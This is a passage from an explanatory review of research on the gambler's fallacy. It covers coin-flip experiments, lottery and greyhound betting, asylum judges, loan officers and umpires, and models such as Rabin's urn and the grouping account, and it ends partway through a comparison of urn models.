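Guseva, Bogler and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation*, tested whether the wording of instructions affects how random people's choices are. Each of 388 people made 1,000 choices between two sides of a coin. The researchers told different groups to choose randomly, choose freely, be as irregular as possible, imagine tossing a fair coin, or say which of two coins looked darker. They then measured how much each choice depended on earlier ones. The groups differed significantly, and people told to be irregular or to imagine tossing a coin produced the most random sequences. Telling people to choose "randomly" may therefore make them look worse at producing random sequences than they are.

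Griffiths and colleagues reply instead that people asked how random a sequence looks are judging what produced it. On this view, the question has a clear meaning even if the instructions do not state it. Consistent responses across tasks might also suggest that people share one idea of randomness, but the evidence for such consistency is mixed. Falk found moderate correlations between the same people's responses to different tasks, while Wiegersma found weak ones or none.

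### How predictable are invented flips?

Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked people to mimic eight flips of a fair coin. They allowed 30 seconds for each string and told participants that payment depended on a computer failing to recognise the flips as human. After removing people who repeated any string more than five times, they had 21,975 strings from 471 people.

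The alternation rate was 52.7%, closer to 50% than in most of the older studies. Clearer instructions, the incentive and the short strings may each have helped. The table compares how often people wrote heads after each sequence of three flips with earlier results from Rapoport and Budescu.

| Last three flips | Heads next, Kleinberg and colleagues | Heads next, Rapoport and Budescu |
|---|---|---|
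| HHH | 48% | 30% |
| TTT | 52% | 70% |
| THH | 46% | 38% |
| HTT | 54% | 62% |
| HTH | 44% | 41% |
| THT | 60% | 59% |
| HHT | 45% | 49% |
| TTH | 52% | 51% |

The effect of three heads in a row differs greatly between the two studies, so the 30% in the older data is a poor guide to what people in general believe. In the newer data, people were more likely to continue a short alternating pattern than to break a streak of three. They wrote heads 60% of the time after THT and 52% after TTT.

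Kleinberg and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the eighth flip of a string from the first seven. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability of heads and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Predicting 50% every time gives an error of 0.250. The best method they tried looked up how often people had written heads after the same seven flips, and its error was 0.243. If those predictions were well calibrated, they typically differed from 50% by only about eight percentage points. People's invented flips are therefore only slightly predictable. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that language models also alternate too much when asked for coin flips, often more than people do.

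Existing psychological theories reduced the error only to 0.249, achieving about 15% of the lookup method's improvement. Standard machine-learning methods did almost as well as the lookup method when they used features psychologists had already identified. Researchers seem to have known roughly which features matter, but not how to combine them.

### An automated search for better models

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for better models of how people judge randomness. Their system, Auto-Psych, started with four models based on earlier theories. It chose pairs of sequences for which the models made different predictions, recruited people online and asked them which sequence in each pair looked more random. One agent then looked for patterns in the answers that the best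 model failed to reproduce, and other agents wrote new models to account for them. Three separate runs of three experiments each collected 23,104 choices from 359 people.

People were told that the coin was fair and that every flip was independent. They still preferred sequences that alternated more than expected by chance, choosing them about 66% of the time. Unclear instructions therefore can't fully explain this preference. But people were also told that there were no right or wrong answers, so their choices show what looked random to them, not what they expected a coin to do next.

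The table compares the models by AIC, a measure of fit where lower is better. AIC equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the log of the probability the fitted model gives to the data.

| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| Best new model | 21,539 |
| Similarity to a typical random sequence, overall and in each short stretch | 26,878 |
| Evidence for a random process over a regular one | 27,830 |
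| Difficulty of encoding | 29,170 |
| Chance of appearing within a longer series of flips | 30,378 |
| Always predicting 50% | 32,029 |

The best new model, which the agents called "Personal pattern detection gain", gives each person an ideal alternation rate. A sequence looks less random the further its alternation rate is from that ideal and the more its numbers of heads and tails differ. The model also adjusts for the longest streak, by an amount that differs between people, and rates sequences with more varied streak lengths as more random. It combines the idea of a typical random sequence with penalties for signs of a regular process.

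It also captures a pattern that the best earlier model missed. People rarely chose a sequence of all heads or all tails, however often the other sequence alternated. The earlier model predicted that they would be closer to indifferent when the other sequence also rarely alternated.

The new model fits better than the original four, but it has 17 parameters for the whole group and six for each person, while none of the originals had more than seven in total. Some of the improvement probably comes from allowing people to differ, which the original models did not do. Prystawski and colleagues removed parts of the new model one at a time and found that they could drop a few with little loss of fit, but the simplest version that still fitted well had more parameters than any of the original models.

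The other two runs produced different models, with AICs of 21,965 and 22,524. Both fitted far better than any of the original four, so a large improvement in fit is not enough to show how people make these judgements.

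## Does the fallacy affect decisions with real stakes?

The Berkeley students' mistaken beliefs about coins cost them only a few cents. Researchers have also looked for the gambler's fallacy among lottery players, who risk their own money, and asylum judges, who decide whether someone can stay in the country. Field records can cover far more decisions than a laboratory experiment, but they rarely show what the decision-makers believed.

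### Lottery numbers that have just won

In Maryland's daily "Pick 3" game, players bet on a three-digit number. Clotfelter and Cook (1991), in *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play*, found that the money bet on a number fell sharply as soon as it won and took several months to return to its former level.

On average, each of the 1,000 numbers wins once in 1,000 draws, or about once every 2.7 years with one draw a day. Players therefore went back to a number long before it would be expected to win again, perhaps because they forgot which numbers had won.

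Maryland lottery players who avoided recent winning numbers lost the same amount per bet, on average, as players who chose at random. As Terrell (1994) explains in *A Test of the Gambler's Fallacy*, a winning 50-cent bet paid $250 whatever the number. Each bet had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, so it returned an average of 25 cents, half its price.

Terrell studied New Jersey's three-digit game to see whether people would still avoid recent winning numbers when doing so cost them money. In this pari-mutuel game, winners share a pool of the money bet, so a number pays more when fewer people choose it. If other players avoid recent winning numbers, those numbers become the best bets. Terrell found that New Jersey players still avoided them, but less than Maryland players did.

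Avoiding recent winning numbers probably costs bettors little. Suppose a lottery divides half the money bet among the winners, and 100 of the 1,000 numbers have won recently and attract a third less money than the average number. A $1 bet on a recent winner then returns 75 cents on average, which is still a loss, and a $1 bet on any other number returns about 48 cents. Picking at random returns about 51 cents, so someone who avoids recent winners loses less than 3 cents more per dollar than someone who picks at random.

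The weaker effect in New Jersey could mean that some players noticed the higher payouts. But players in the two states may differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow the results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payouts.

Lottery-wide totals also hide differences between players. According to *Number preferences in lotteries*, frequent players avoid recent winning numbers, while infrequent players chase them. In the Danish state lottery, where researchers could follow individual players, people tended to avoid the previous week's numbers but favour numbers that had come up several weeks in a row. People may think a number is less likely to come up again after one win but see it as lucky after several. Neither habit changes the chance of winning, but either can change the size of the prize when winners share a pool, because a win on numbers that others avoid is likely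 to be split among fewer people.

The type of game may matter too. *Judgment Error in Lottery Play* (Kong, Granic and colleagues, 2020) compared two lotteries with fixed payouts. Players of a Chinese three-digit game avoided recent winning numbers, as players did in Maryland. In a four-digit game in Southeast Asia that picks 23 winning numbers at a time, past winning numbers instead attracted a larger share of the bets.

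Many players drop the same number soon after it wins. Whims alone would not produce this pattern, though a whim might lead an individual player who thinks all numbers are equally likely to drop a recent winner. In *Lotteries in the Real World* (1991), Clotfelter and Cook argue that many players believe they can improve their chances by adjusting their bets to recent results, dreams or other omens, and that state lottery advertising encourages this belief.

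### Roulette and greyhound racing

Croson and Sundali (2005), in *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand*, studied videotapes of casino customers betting. They found small but statistically significant biases in the same direction as those in laboratory experiments. In their later paper on roulette, they found that gamblers differed greatly, and that those who showed more of the gambler's fallacy also tended to show more of the hot-hand bias.

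Choosing red or black does not change a roulette player's expected loss, just as choosing a number does not change a Maryland lottery player's, so even a slight feeling that black is due can decide a bet.

Mistaken beliefs can be costly in pari-mutuel betting because they affect the odds. *Biases in Assessments of Probabilities* (Terrell, 1998) found consistent evidence of the gambler's fallacy at a greyhound park in Kansas City, Kansas. Bettors also overestimated the chances of the favourite and of the dog in the "lucky" seventh position. Terrell compared the park's first season, in 1989, with its 1994 season and found signs that bettors had learned from experience.

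### How to look for the fallacy in professional decisions

Unlike a roulette player, a judge or loan officer has evidence about the case at hand, so a mistaken expectation should matter most when that evidence is weak. Suppose a loan officer normally gives a loan a 50% chance of being good, but lowers this to 45% after seeing a good loan. If the next file contains no useful information, the estimate stays at 45%. If it contains evidence that is 100 times as likely for a good loan as for a bad one, the estimate rises to 98.8%, compared with 99.0% if the officer had started from 50%.

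Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this effect among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. They estimated how each decision depended on the one before:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁ × Y(t−1) + controls

Here Y is 1 for a positive decision, such as granting asylum, and 0 for a negative one. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the probability of a positive decision when the previous decision was positive rather than negative. If cases come in random order and people judge them only on their merits, β₁ should be zero. If people tend to reverse their previous decision, β₁ is negative.

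Chen and colleagues also estimated the share of decisions that would have been different without this tendency. If a is the overall share of positive decisions, then

share reversed = −2 × β₁ × a × (1 − a)

For example, if half of all decisions are positive and a positive decision lowers the chance that the next one is positive by 10 percentage points, the bias reverses about 5% of decisions. The formula assumes that the bias does not change the overall share of positive decisions.

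Differences between people can distort these estimates. A lenient judge grants many cases in a row and a strict one denies many, so each judge's decisions resemble one another even if the order has no effect. Comparing each decision with the judge's own average can make successive decisions seem to differ more than they do if that average includes the current decision. For a given average, a grant leaves slightly fewer grants for the rest of the series, much as dealing a red card leaves fewer reds in the deck. Chen and colleagues avoided this by leaving the current decision out of their averages.

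### Asylum judges

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions made by 357 judges in 45 US immigration courts between 1985 and 2013. Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and judges generally heard them in the order they arrived. A war might bring many strong cases at once, but this would make neighbouring decisions more alike, which is the opposite of the fallacy's effect.

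Chen and colleagues also controlled for how many of the judge's last five decisions were grants. In effect, they compared judges with the same number of recent grants who differed in whether their latest decision was a grant.

| Decisions included | Number of decisions | Fall in the chance of asylum after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | 0.5 points |
| Excluding judges who granted under 20% or over 80% of similar cases | 80,733 | 1.1 points |
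| Also requiring the previous case to be on the same day | 36,389 | 1.6 points |
| Also requiring both cases to be of the same type | 23,990 | 3.3 points |

In one type of case, the applicant came forward voluntarily, and in the other, the government had already begun deportation proceedings.

The estimate for all decisions is small and uncertain, with a standard error of 0.3 points. It implies that judges reversed about 0.2% of decisions, or roughly 340 cases. The 3.3-point estimate implies reversals in 1.6% of the smaller group, or about 380 cases. The totals are similar because the effect was close to zero among judges with extreme grant rates and when consecutive cases were of different types.

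Longer streaks had a larger effect. The chance of asylum was 5.5 percentage points lower after two grants in a row than after two denials. Compared with the same baseline, it was 3.7 points lower after a denial followed by a grant, and 0.8 points lower after a grant followed by a denial, though this last difference was not statistically significant.

Experience seemed to reduce the effect. In the smallest group in the table, a previous grant lowered the chance of asylum by 4.8 percentage points for judges with up to eight years' experience and by 1.6 points for those with more. The effect also shrank as the same judges gained experience, so the difference is not just due to which judges stayed in the job. But experienced judges may still expect reversals and be less swayed by that expectation because they get more information from each case or have more confidence in it.

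The effect also depended on how readily a judge granted asylum, since a judge who denies almost everyone has little room to alternate between granting and denying. It was 6.8 points for judges who granted between 30% and 70% of similar cases, and absent among the other judges in this group.

A grant lowered the next applicant's chance by 6.2 points when the two applicants had the same nationality and by 2.0 points when they did not. This may be because the previous case comes to mind more easily when it resembles the current one. The effect also appeared about twice as large within a day as between days, but that difference was not statistically significant.

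The way Chen and colleagues identified families may explain part of the difference between nationalities. Relatives nearly always receive the same decision, so the researchers counted each family as one case, and they used matching decisions to help identify relatives. If a judge hears two applicants in a row with the same lawyer and nationality, the applicants may count as one family if both are granted, but they count as two cases if one is granted and the other denied. This removes some matching decisions but keeps the mismatched ones, so judges appear to alternate more than they do.

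Chen and colleagues recognised this risk and used strict rules for identifying families. They also noted that relatives almost always share a nationality, so this kind of error cannot easily explain the 2.0-point effect between applicants of different nationalities. The 2.0-point estimate is therefore safer than the 6.2-point one.

A remaining possibility is that strong and weak cases happened to alternate. Chen and colleagues (2015), in slides on the study, tested this by predicting each applicant's chance of asylum from recorded characteristics. After a grant, the next applicant's predicted chance was about 0.3 points higher, which would make another grant more likely. But this test cannot rule out alternation in aspects of the cases missing from the court records.

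### Loan officers

The loan data come from an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper. They recruited 188 loan officers who averaged about ten years' experience in banking. In each session, an officer reviewed six real past loan applications, in random order, and decided which to approve. The researchers counted a loan as good if a bank had approved it and the borrower had not defaulted.

The decisions did not affect any borrowers, so the stakes for the officers were their pay and reputation. They knew they would receive a report on their overall accuracy, which their employers might see. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of three pay schemes. The last two columns show how approving one loan changed the chance of approving the next. Moderate officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions.

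| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject a loan | All officers | Moderate officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | −8.1 points | −22.5 points |
| Stronger | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | −0.7 points | −5.3 points |
| Strongest | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | +1.0 points | −5.3 points |

Under flat pay, the estimates imply that officers reversed 2.6% of decisions overall and 9% among moderates. The 9% figure is the largest in the study, but it is based on only about 280 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.5-point effect runs from about 10 to 35 points.

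The comparison suggests that rewarding accuracy reduces the bias, but the schemes also differed in which decision paid more. Flat pay gave officers 20 rupees for approving any loan and nothing for rejecting one, so anyone interested only in money should have approved every loan. Officers still rejected 19% of loans, presumably out of professional pride or concern for their reputation.

Officers who spent longer on a file also showed less bias. In the fitted model, the effect of a previous approval is 12.7 points for a one-minute review, 6.8 points for a two-minute review and zero at about four and a half minutes. But the officers chose how long to spend, so those who read slowly might be less biased for some other reason.

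Cole and colleagues designed each session of the experiment to contain four good loans and two bad ones, and 85% of sessions did. In such a session, the next loan had a 60% chance of being good after a good loan and an 80% chance after a bad one. Anyone who knew this would have been right to expect a reversal, as is someone watching cards dealt from a deck.

The officers did not know the design. The researchers had told them that the files came at random from a large pool in which about two thirds of loans were good. The effect was also largest under flat pay, whereas officers who had worked out the design should have used it most when they had the most money at stake. Recognising good loans seems to explain little of the alternation, because the effect under flat pay fell only from 8.1 to 7.1 points when Chen and colleagues controlled for the quality of the current loan.

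### Baseball umpires

In baseball, when the batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire must call it a strike or a ball. It should be a strike if it passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate roughly between the batter's knees and mid-chest. Cameras in Major League stadiums measure where each pitch crossed the plate, so researchers can check the umpire's calls.

Chen and colleagues studied about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires between 2008 and 2012. The umpires called 31% of the pitches strikes and were right 87% of the time. Pitchers choose where to throw, so the order of pitches is not random, and the researchers controlled for whether each pitch was truly a strike, where it crossed the plate, and its speed and spin. They also controlled for the score and the number of balls and strikes so far. With these controls, the previous call should have no effect on the next one.

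| Pitches included | Fall in the chance of a strike call after a strike call |
|---|---|
| All calls | 0.9 points |
| Calls on consecutive pitches | 1.5 points |
| Consecutive, current pitch within 1.5 inches of the zone's edge | 3.5 points |
| Consecutive, current pitch clearly inside or outside the zone | 0.2 points |

As expected, the effect was largest when the evidence was weakest. It was also larger when the two calls came on consecutive pitches.

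The estimate for all calls implies that umpires reversed about 0.4% of them, or roughly one call every two games. Some of these reversals would have corrected a wrong call, so the number of extra mistakes is smaller. The bias was about a quarter smaller for each standard deviation increase in an umpire's accuracy in other games.

After a called strike, the next pitch that the batter left alone was 1.7 percentage points more likely to be a true strike, so pitchers did not cause the effect by alternating between strikes and balls. If the controls for location were imperfect, this pattern would make the measured bias smaller than the real one.

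### Other reasons to alternate

People can alternate their decisions without believing that chance corrects itself. For example, a judge might aim to grant a certain share of cases. None of the three groups had official quotas, but some people in them might have set their own.

When one of their last two decisions was positive and the other negative, judges and umpires were less likely to make another positive decision if the positive one was more recent. The evidence for this is very strong for umpires and borderline for judges (p = 0.050). A quota should not produce this pattern, because someone with a quota should care about how many positive decisions they have made, regardless of order.

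The loan officers do not fit this pattern. Compared with officers who had just rejected two loans, they were 6.9 points less likely to approve the next loan after an approval followed by a rejection, but only 3.2 points less likely after a rejection followed by an approval. Under the gambler's fallacy, the more recent approval should have had the larger effect. The difference was barely significant among all officers (p = 0.048) and not significant among moderate officers. The loan results are therefore weaker evidence against personal quotas. The smaller effect under stronger pay is still evidence against them, because officers paid for accuracy should have been more eager to meet a target if they thought it would make them more accurate.

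People might also alternate because they are still learning where to set their standards. A new judge who grants several cases in a row might decide they have been too generous. But the judges and loan officers typically had years of experience, and baseball's rules set the standard for umpires.

The baseball results do not fit well with "make-up calls", in which umpires compensate a team for an earlier mistake, as fans often suspect. Make-up calls should produce the largest effect after wrong calls, but a strike call lowered the chance of another by 1.8 percentage points when the first was correct and by only 0.7 when it was wrong. The effect was also large after obvious calls, which umpires had little reason to regret. Chen and colleagues also did not find that umpires evened things out when the other team came to bat.

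A related possibility is that professionals understand chance but worry about how a streak will look to others. An asylum judge who grants five cases in a row might seem too lenient to anyone who believes that strong and weak cases should alternate. The fallacy would then still affect the judge's decision, but through other people's mistaken beliefs.

Concern about appearances is unlikely to explain the loan results, because the officers knew that nobody would be told the order of their decisions. Asylum judges had some protection from public opinion, since they received fixed salaries and typically served until retirement. Among umpires, the effect was larger at important moments and in games with the biggest crowds, though both differences were small. This pattern could reflect concern about appearances. It also suggests that higher stakes do not always reduce the bias.

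Contrast with the previous case is the hardest explanation to separate from the gambler's fallacy, because both can produce the same decisions. An ordinary loan application may look worse after an excellent one. Bhargava and Fisman found a similar effect at speed-dating events, where people were more likely to reject someone after meeting a very attractive person. Contrast changes how a case looks once someone sees it, whereas the fallacy changes what they expect beforehand.

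Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish the gambler's fallacy from contrast effects by measuring the quality of the previous case. If contrast explains the results, an applicant's chances should be lower after a strong case than after a weak one that received the same decision. The 2015 slides show no such pattern. For judges, a stronger previous case slightly raised the next applicant's chances, and for loan officers it made almost no difference.

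This test is not conclusive, because the measures of quality were imperfect and the decision itself may have been a better sign of how strong a case seemed. The baseball results also fit contrast slightly better, since the effect was larger after obvious calls (1.8 points) than after ambiguous ones (1.2 points). But the gambler's fallacy might produce the same pattern, because umpires can be surer that the last pitch was a strike when the call was obvious.

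The 2015 slides listed contrast among the less likely explanations. In 2016, Chen and colleagues still thought the gambler's fallacy fitted the evidence best, but said they could not completely rule out contrast. An experiment could test the two explanations more directly by asking loan officers, before they open the next file, how likely that loan is to be good.

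## Why do people believe that chance corrects itself?

Some lottery players drop a number after it wins, and some students put the chance of another head at 40%. Both groups seem to believe that chance evens itself out within a few trials. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known explanation of this belief in the 1970s, and the economist Matthew Rabin later turned their explanation into a mathematical model. Other psychologists think the explanation is incomplete because it does not cover why people connect separate coin flips at all.

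### Small samples that resemble the whole

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, argued that people expect even a small random sample to resemble its population in every important way. A fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run, so people expect about half heads in any short stretch. A stretch that begins with four heads can balance only if tails then come up more often.

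Tversky and Kahneman saw this as part of a wider habit they called judgement by representativeness. They describe it as comparing the essential features of an event with those of the process behind it (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973). A series of coin flips then seems likely if it has about as many heads as tails and looks irregular.

*Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning* reproduces a 1972 problem in which Kahneman and Tversky told people about a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 of the families, the boys and girls were born in the order GBGBBG. People were asked how many families had the order BGBBBB. If boys and girls are equally likely, the best estimate is also 72, but 75 of 92 people thought the second order was less common. Most also thought GBBGBG was more likely than BBBGGG, although both have three boys and three girls.

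Another question tests the belief in self-correction more directly. The average IQ of a city's eighth graders is known to be 100. A researcher picks 50 of them at random, and the first child tested has an IQ of 150. What average should the researcher expect for the whole sample? The other 49 children should still average 100, so the answer is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, or 101. Tversky and Kahneman report that surprisingly many people said 100. Rabin (2000) reports, in the working-paper version of *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, that when Abraham and Schulz repeated the question, 13 of 22 people said 100 and only three said 101.

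Tversky and Kahneman thought that only a belief in self-correction could justify the answer 100, since the other 49 children would have to average just under 99. But people might just be repeating the figure in the question without thinking about the other children.

### What researchers expected from their own experiments

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that scientists shared these intuitions, so they gave questionnaires to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, where z measures how far a result lies from the average expected by chance alone). The psychologists had to estimate the probability that a new group of 10 people would give a significant result on its own.

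The median answer was about 85%, but a better answer is 48%. If the true effect is as large as the one in the first experiment, a group half the size should give a z of about 2.23 × √(1/2), or 1.58, just short of the 1.645 needed for significance in the one-tailed test the question specified. The second group would therefore succeed slightly less than half the time. Only nine of the 84 psychologists gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

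Another question was about a doctoral student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals. Most of the psychologists recommended repeating the experiment, typically with 20 animals, which would give only slightly better than an even chance of a significant result. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the repeat showed a smaller, non-significant effect in the same direction. The most common answer, given by 30 of 77 people, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, even though the difference was well within the range of chance and probably needed no explanation.

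In Tversky and Kahneman's survey, mathematical psychologists gave much the same answers as other psychologists, so training in probability did not seem to remove the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that either audience was typical of its profession. They tested trust in small samples and did not ask anyone to predict a reversal.

Tijms argues in *Chance* that trusting small samples too much is a different error from the gambler's fallacy. Suppose two men and eight women walk past a window. Someone making the first error might conclude that the town has more women than men, and expect the next person to be a woman. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy would expect a man. Tijms instead attributes the fallacy to people's intuitive grasp of a "law of averages". They know that the share of heads in repeated coin tosses tends towards 50%, but they have no intuitive sense of how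 long this takes, and some assume that it happens quickly.

Tijms supports this explanation with argument rather than experiment, and the explanation still assumes that people expect short samples to match the overall rate. That expectation can also produce both reactions to the passers-by. Someone who already knows that half the town's residents are women may feel, after the first ten, that men are due, while a visitor who doesn't know the proportion may treat the ten as a reliable guide to it.

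### Rabin's urn

Rabin (2002) showed mathematically how one belief can produce both reactions. In his model, outcomes are independent and have a fixed rate, but a believer in the law of small numbers imagines something different:

1. An urn contains N balls, and the share marked "heads" equals the coin's rate.
2. Each flip draws a ball and does not put it back.
3. After every two draws, someone refills the urn.

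With N = 10 and a fair coin, the urn starts with five heads and five tails. After one head, four of the remaining nine balls are heads, so the believer thinks the chance of another head is 4/9, or about 44%. After one tail, it is 5/9. In general, if the rate of heads is θ, the believer's probability of a second head after a first is

(θN − 1) / (N − 1)

A smaller urn produces a stronger bias, because each ball makes up a larger share of the total.

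| Balls in the urn | Chance of another head after one head | Chance that two flips are both heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 24.7% |
| No limit (correct) | 50% | 25% |

The believer in effect treats the coin like a deck of cards.

Without the refills, the urn would eventually run out, and after five heads in a row the believer would be certain of a tail. Rabin admits that refilling after exactly two draws is artificial. He chose it because it makes each pair of flips independent of every other pair, which simplifies the mathematics.

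### Reading too much into a short record

Now suppose the believer does not know the rate. In Rabin's example, an investor wants to know how skilled a financial analyst is. A bad analyst succeeds in a quarter of years, an average analyst in half and a good analyst in three quarters. The investor thinks the three types are equally common and imagines an urn of four balls for each analyst. The analyst then succeeds two years in a row.

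| Type of analyst | True chance of two successes | Believer's chance of two successes | Correct probability of this type after two successes | Believer's probability of this type after two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1/16 | 0 | 7% | 0% |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/6 | 29% | 25% |
| Good | 9/16 | 1/2 | 64% | 75% |

A bad analyst's urn contains only one success, so the believer thinks a bad analyst can't succeed twice in a row. A good analyst's urn contains three, so drawing one lowers the chance of another by less. The believer therefore takes two successes as stronger evidence of skill than they are.

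This mistake can make people see differences in skill that do not exist. If every analyst is average, then over two years a quarter will succeed twice, a quarter will fail twice and half will do one of each. With urns of four balls, the believer expects only a sixth of average analysts to succeed twice and a sixth to fail twice, so there seem to be too many extreme records. To the believer, the only mixture of types that fits the results is half good analysts and half bad ones, with no average analysts. Rabin suggests that beliefs like these may lead people to pay for advice from experts who have no special skill.

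Over a long record, the believer can make the opposite error. A good analyst will occasionally fail two years in a row, but an urn with three successes and one failure cannot produce two failures. The believer eventually sees both a pair of failures and a pair of successes from the same urn, which only an average analyst's urn can produce. So the believer decides that the analyst is average, even though three quarters of the analyst's years are successful.

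A 1987 experiment by Camerer provides some evidence that people infer too much from short samples. Students saw three balls drawn from one of two urns, with each ball put back before the next draw. One urn had twice as many black balls as red, and the other had the opposite mix. The students then traded assets whose value depended on which urn had been used. When the three balls matched an urn's proportions exactly, such as two black and one red, market prices showed that students were too confident in that urn. This mistake persisted through fifty rounds. But Camerer found no significant over-inference when all three balls were the same colour, although Rabin's model predicts it there too. The results fit representativeness better, because only the mixed samples have the same proportions as an urn.

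### Blocks and pauses

Someone who expects coin flips to balance must have some idea of which flips should balance. Christopher Roney and Lana Trick proposed that people first group events, much as they see nearby dots as a single shape, and expect balance only within a group. On this view, people would not commit the fallacy if they saw each flip as a separate event.

Roney and Trick (2003) tested this idea with coin tosses divided into blocks. Everyone saw the same six outcomes, which ended in a streak. Some people then predicted the seventh toss of the same block, while others predicted the first toss of a new block. In the same block, 48 of 66 people (73%) predicted a reversal, compared with 21 of 59 (36%) in a new block, although starting a new block changed nothing about the coin. In the same block, people who predicted a reversal bet about 50% more on average than those who predicted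 that the streak would continue. In a new block, the two groups bet almost the same.

Grouping does not fully explain these results. If a new block had simply made people ignore the earlier tosses, about half should have predicted each outcome. Instead, 64% predicted that the streak would continue. If people guessed at random, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

A pause can have an effect similar to that of a new block. Rabin describes an experiment in which Gold and Hester asked 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh to bet on a coin with a red side and a black side. The experimenter flipped the coin too far away for the students to see and reported outcomes fixed in advance, including four reds in a row on flips 19 to 22. Before the next flip, each student chose between a certain 70 points and a gamble that paid 100 points or nothing. The gamble paid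 on red for half the students and on black for the rest.

One group did 24 minutes of word puzzles before the first flip, and another did the same just after the four reds. The table shows how many students chose the guaranteed points.

| When students did the puzzles | Students who needed red | Students who needed black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flip | 24 of 29 (83%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 56 points |
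| After the four reds | 18 of 32 (56%) | 13 of 29 (45%) | 11 points |

Without a pause after the streak, students were much more willing to bet on black than on red. After a pause, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because the experimenter had the students who paused review all the earlier flips just before they continued.

With a fair coin, the gamble was worth an average of 50 points, 20 fewer than the certain option. Some students would have gambled anyway, since earlier tests suggested they liked risk enough to find the two options about equally attractive at even odds. But a liking for risk cannot explain why they gambled so much more often on black.

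### Does regrouping reduce the error?

If the grouping account is right, presenting outcomes separately might help people avoid the fallacy. Choi, Kim and Son (2025), in *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies*, tested this with 133 students, who watched video clips of coin tosses and predicted each outcome. The researchers compared predictions made after the same six outcomes in two conditions. In one, trials had seven tosses, so the next toss was the last of the same trial. In the other, trials had six tosses, so the next toss was the first of a new trial. Each student made eight such predictions in each condition.

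Choi and colleagues divided students into three groups by how they predicted the seventh toss of the same trial: mostly reversals, mostly continuations, or an even split. The table shows how often each group predicted that the streak would continue. The last column shows the calculated results of the same sorting if everyone guessed at random.

| Students' predictions in the same trial | Number | Same trial | New trial | Same trial, random guessing |
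|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reversals | 32 | 30% | 50% | 31% |
| Evenly split | 36 | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Mostly continuations | 65 | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| Everyone | 133 | 57% | 53% | 50% |

Both biased groups moved closer to 50% in the new trial, and Choi and colleagues concluded that separating the tosses had reduced both biases. But the groups would have moved closer to 50% even if separation had no effect. Some people who guess at random will predict several reversals by luck, and on their next eight guesses they will average about 50%. The students who mostly predicted reversals went from 30% to 50%, almost exactly what random guessing would produce. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that chance could have put some students in the wrong group.

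Comparing all the students avoids this problem. They predicted a continuation 57% of the time in the same trial and 53% in a new one, so as a group they showed no gambler's fallacy for the separation to reduce. One reason may be that the researchers did not tell them the coin was fair.

Separating the tosses did make them seem less connected. Students rated their agreement that the earlier results were related to their prediction on a scale from 1 to 5. Leaving out the evenly split students, the average was 2.98 when the predicted toss was in the same trial and 2.64 when it was in a new one. The evidence that regrouping reduces the gambler's fallacy itself still comes mainly from the older experiments with blocks and pauses.

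### A long streak or too many heads?

In *Explaining the gambler's fallacy* (2015), Roney and Sansone tested the grouping account against the law of small numbers. They asked 61 students to make hypothetical guesses and bets after 12 coin tosses. The first eight tosses were the same for everyone, and the last four were either THHH, which left a streak of heads going, or HHHT, which ended it. (Some students saw the same patterns with heads and tails swapped.) Heads led by eight to four either way, so anyone who expected the whole series to balance should have predicted tails in both cases. Students showed the gambler's fallacy only when the streak was still going.

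Choi and colleagues repeated this comparison and found that ending the streak did not make the earlier tosses seem less related to the next one. Across all their students, predictions also favoured the more common side at similar rates, 52% when the streak was still going and 55% when it had ended.

Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler’s Fallacy*, suggest instead that people may expect tails after HHHHTH because there have been too many heads overall, even though the current streak is only one head long. In their theory, a person has a benchmark for the share of heads and thinks the outcome that would bring the share closer to it is more likely. If the benchmark is one half, the person expects tails here, because a tail would make the share 5/7, while another head would make it 6/7. A person with this benchmark should always expect whichever side is behind.

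Noor and Payró prove that a person's benchmark can sometimes be calculated exactly from the probabilities they give, without knowing the true rate. Their theory can therefore describe beliefs about things like share prices, where nobody knows the true process and expecting a reversal need not be a mistake. They did not test the theory in an experiment. Its prediction for a fair coin is hard to reconcile with Roney and Sansone's results, because heads were ahead whether or not the streak had ended.

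But those results do not rule out every version of the law of small numbers. Rabin mentions a more realistic urn that has a one-half chance of being refilled after each draw. Suppose such an urn holds six balls and is full before the last four tosses. The believer would put the chance of tails at about 60% after THHH but only 52% after HHHT. The last toss in HHHT removes a tail from the urn, and the earlier heads matter less because someone may have refilled the urn since.

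The same urn fits some of the Berkeley students' estimates for streaks in sets of ten flips. The table compares the students' average estimates with the believer's probability of another head under three versions of the urn.

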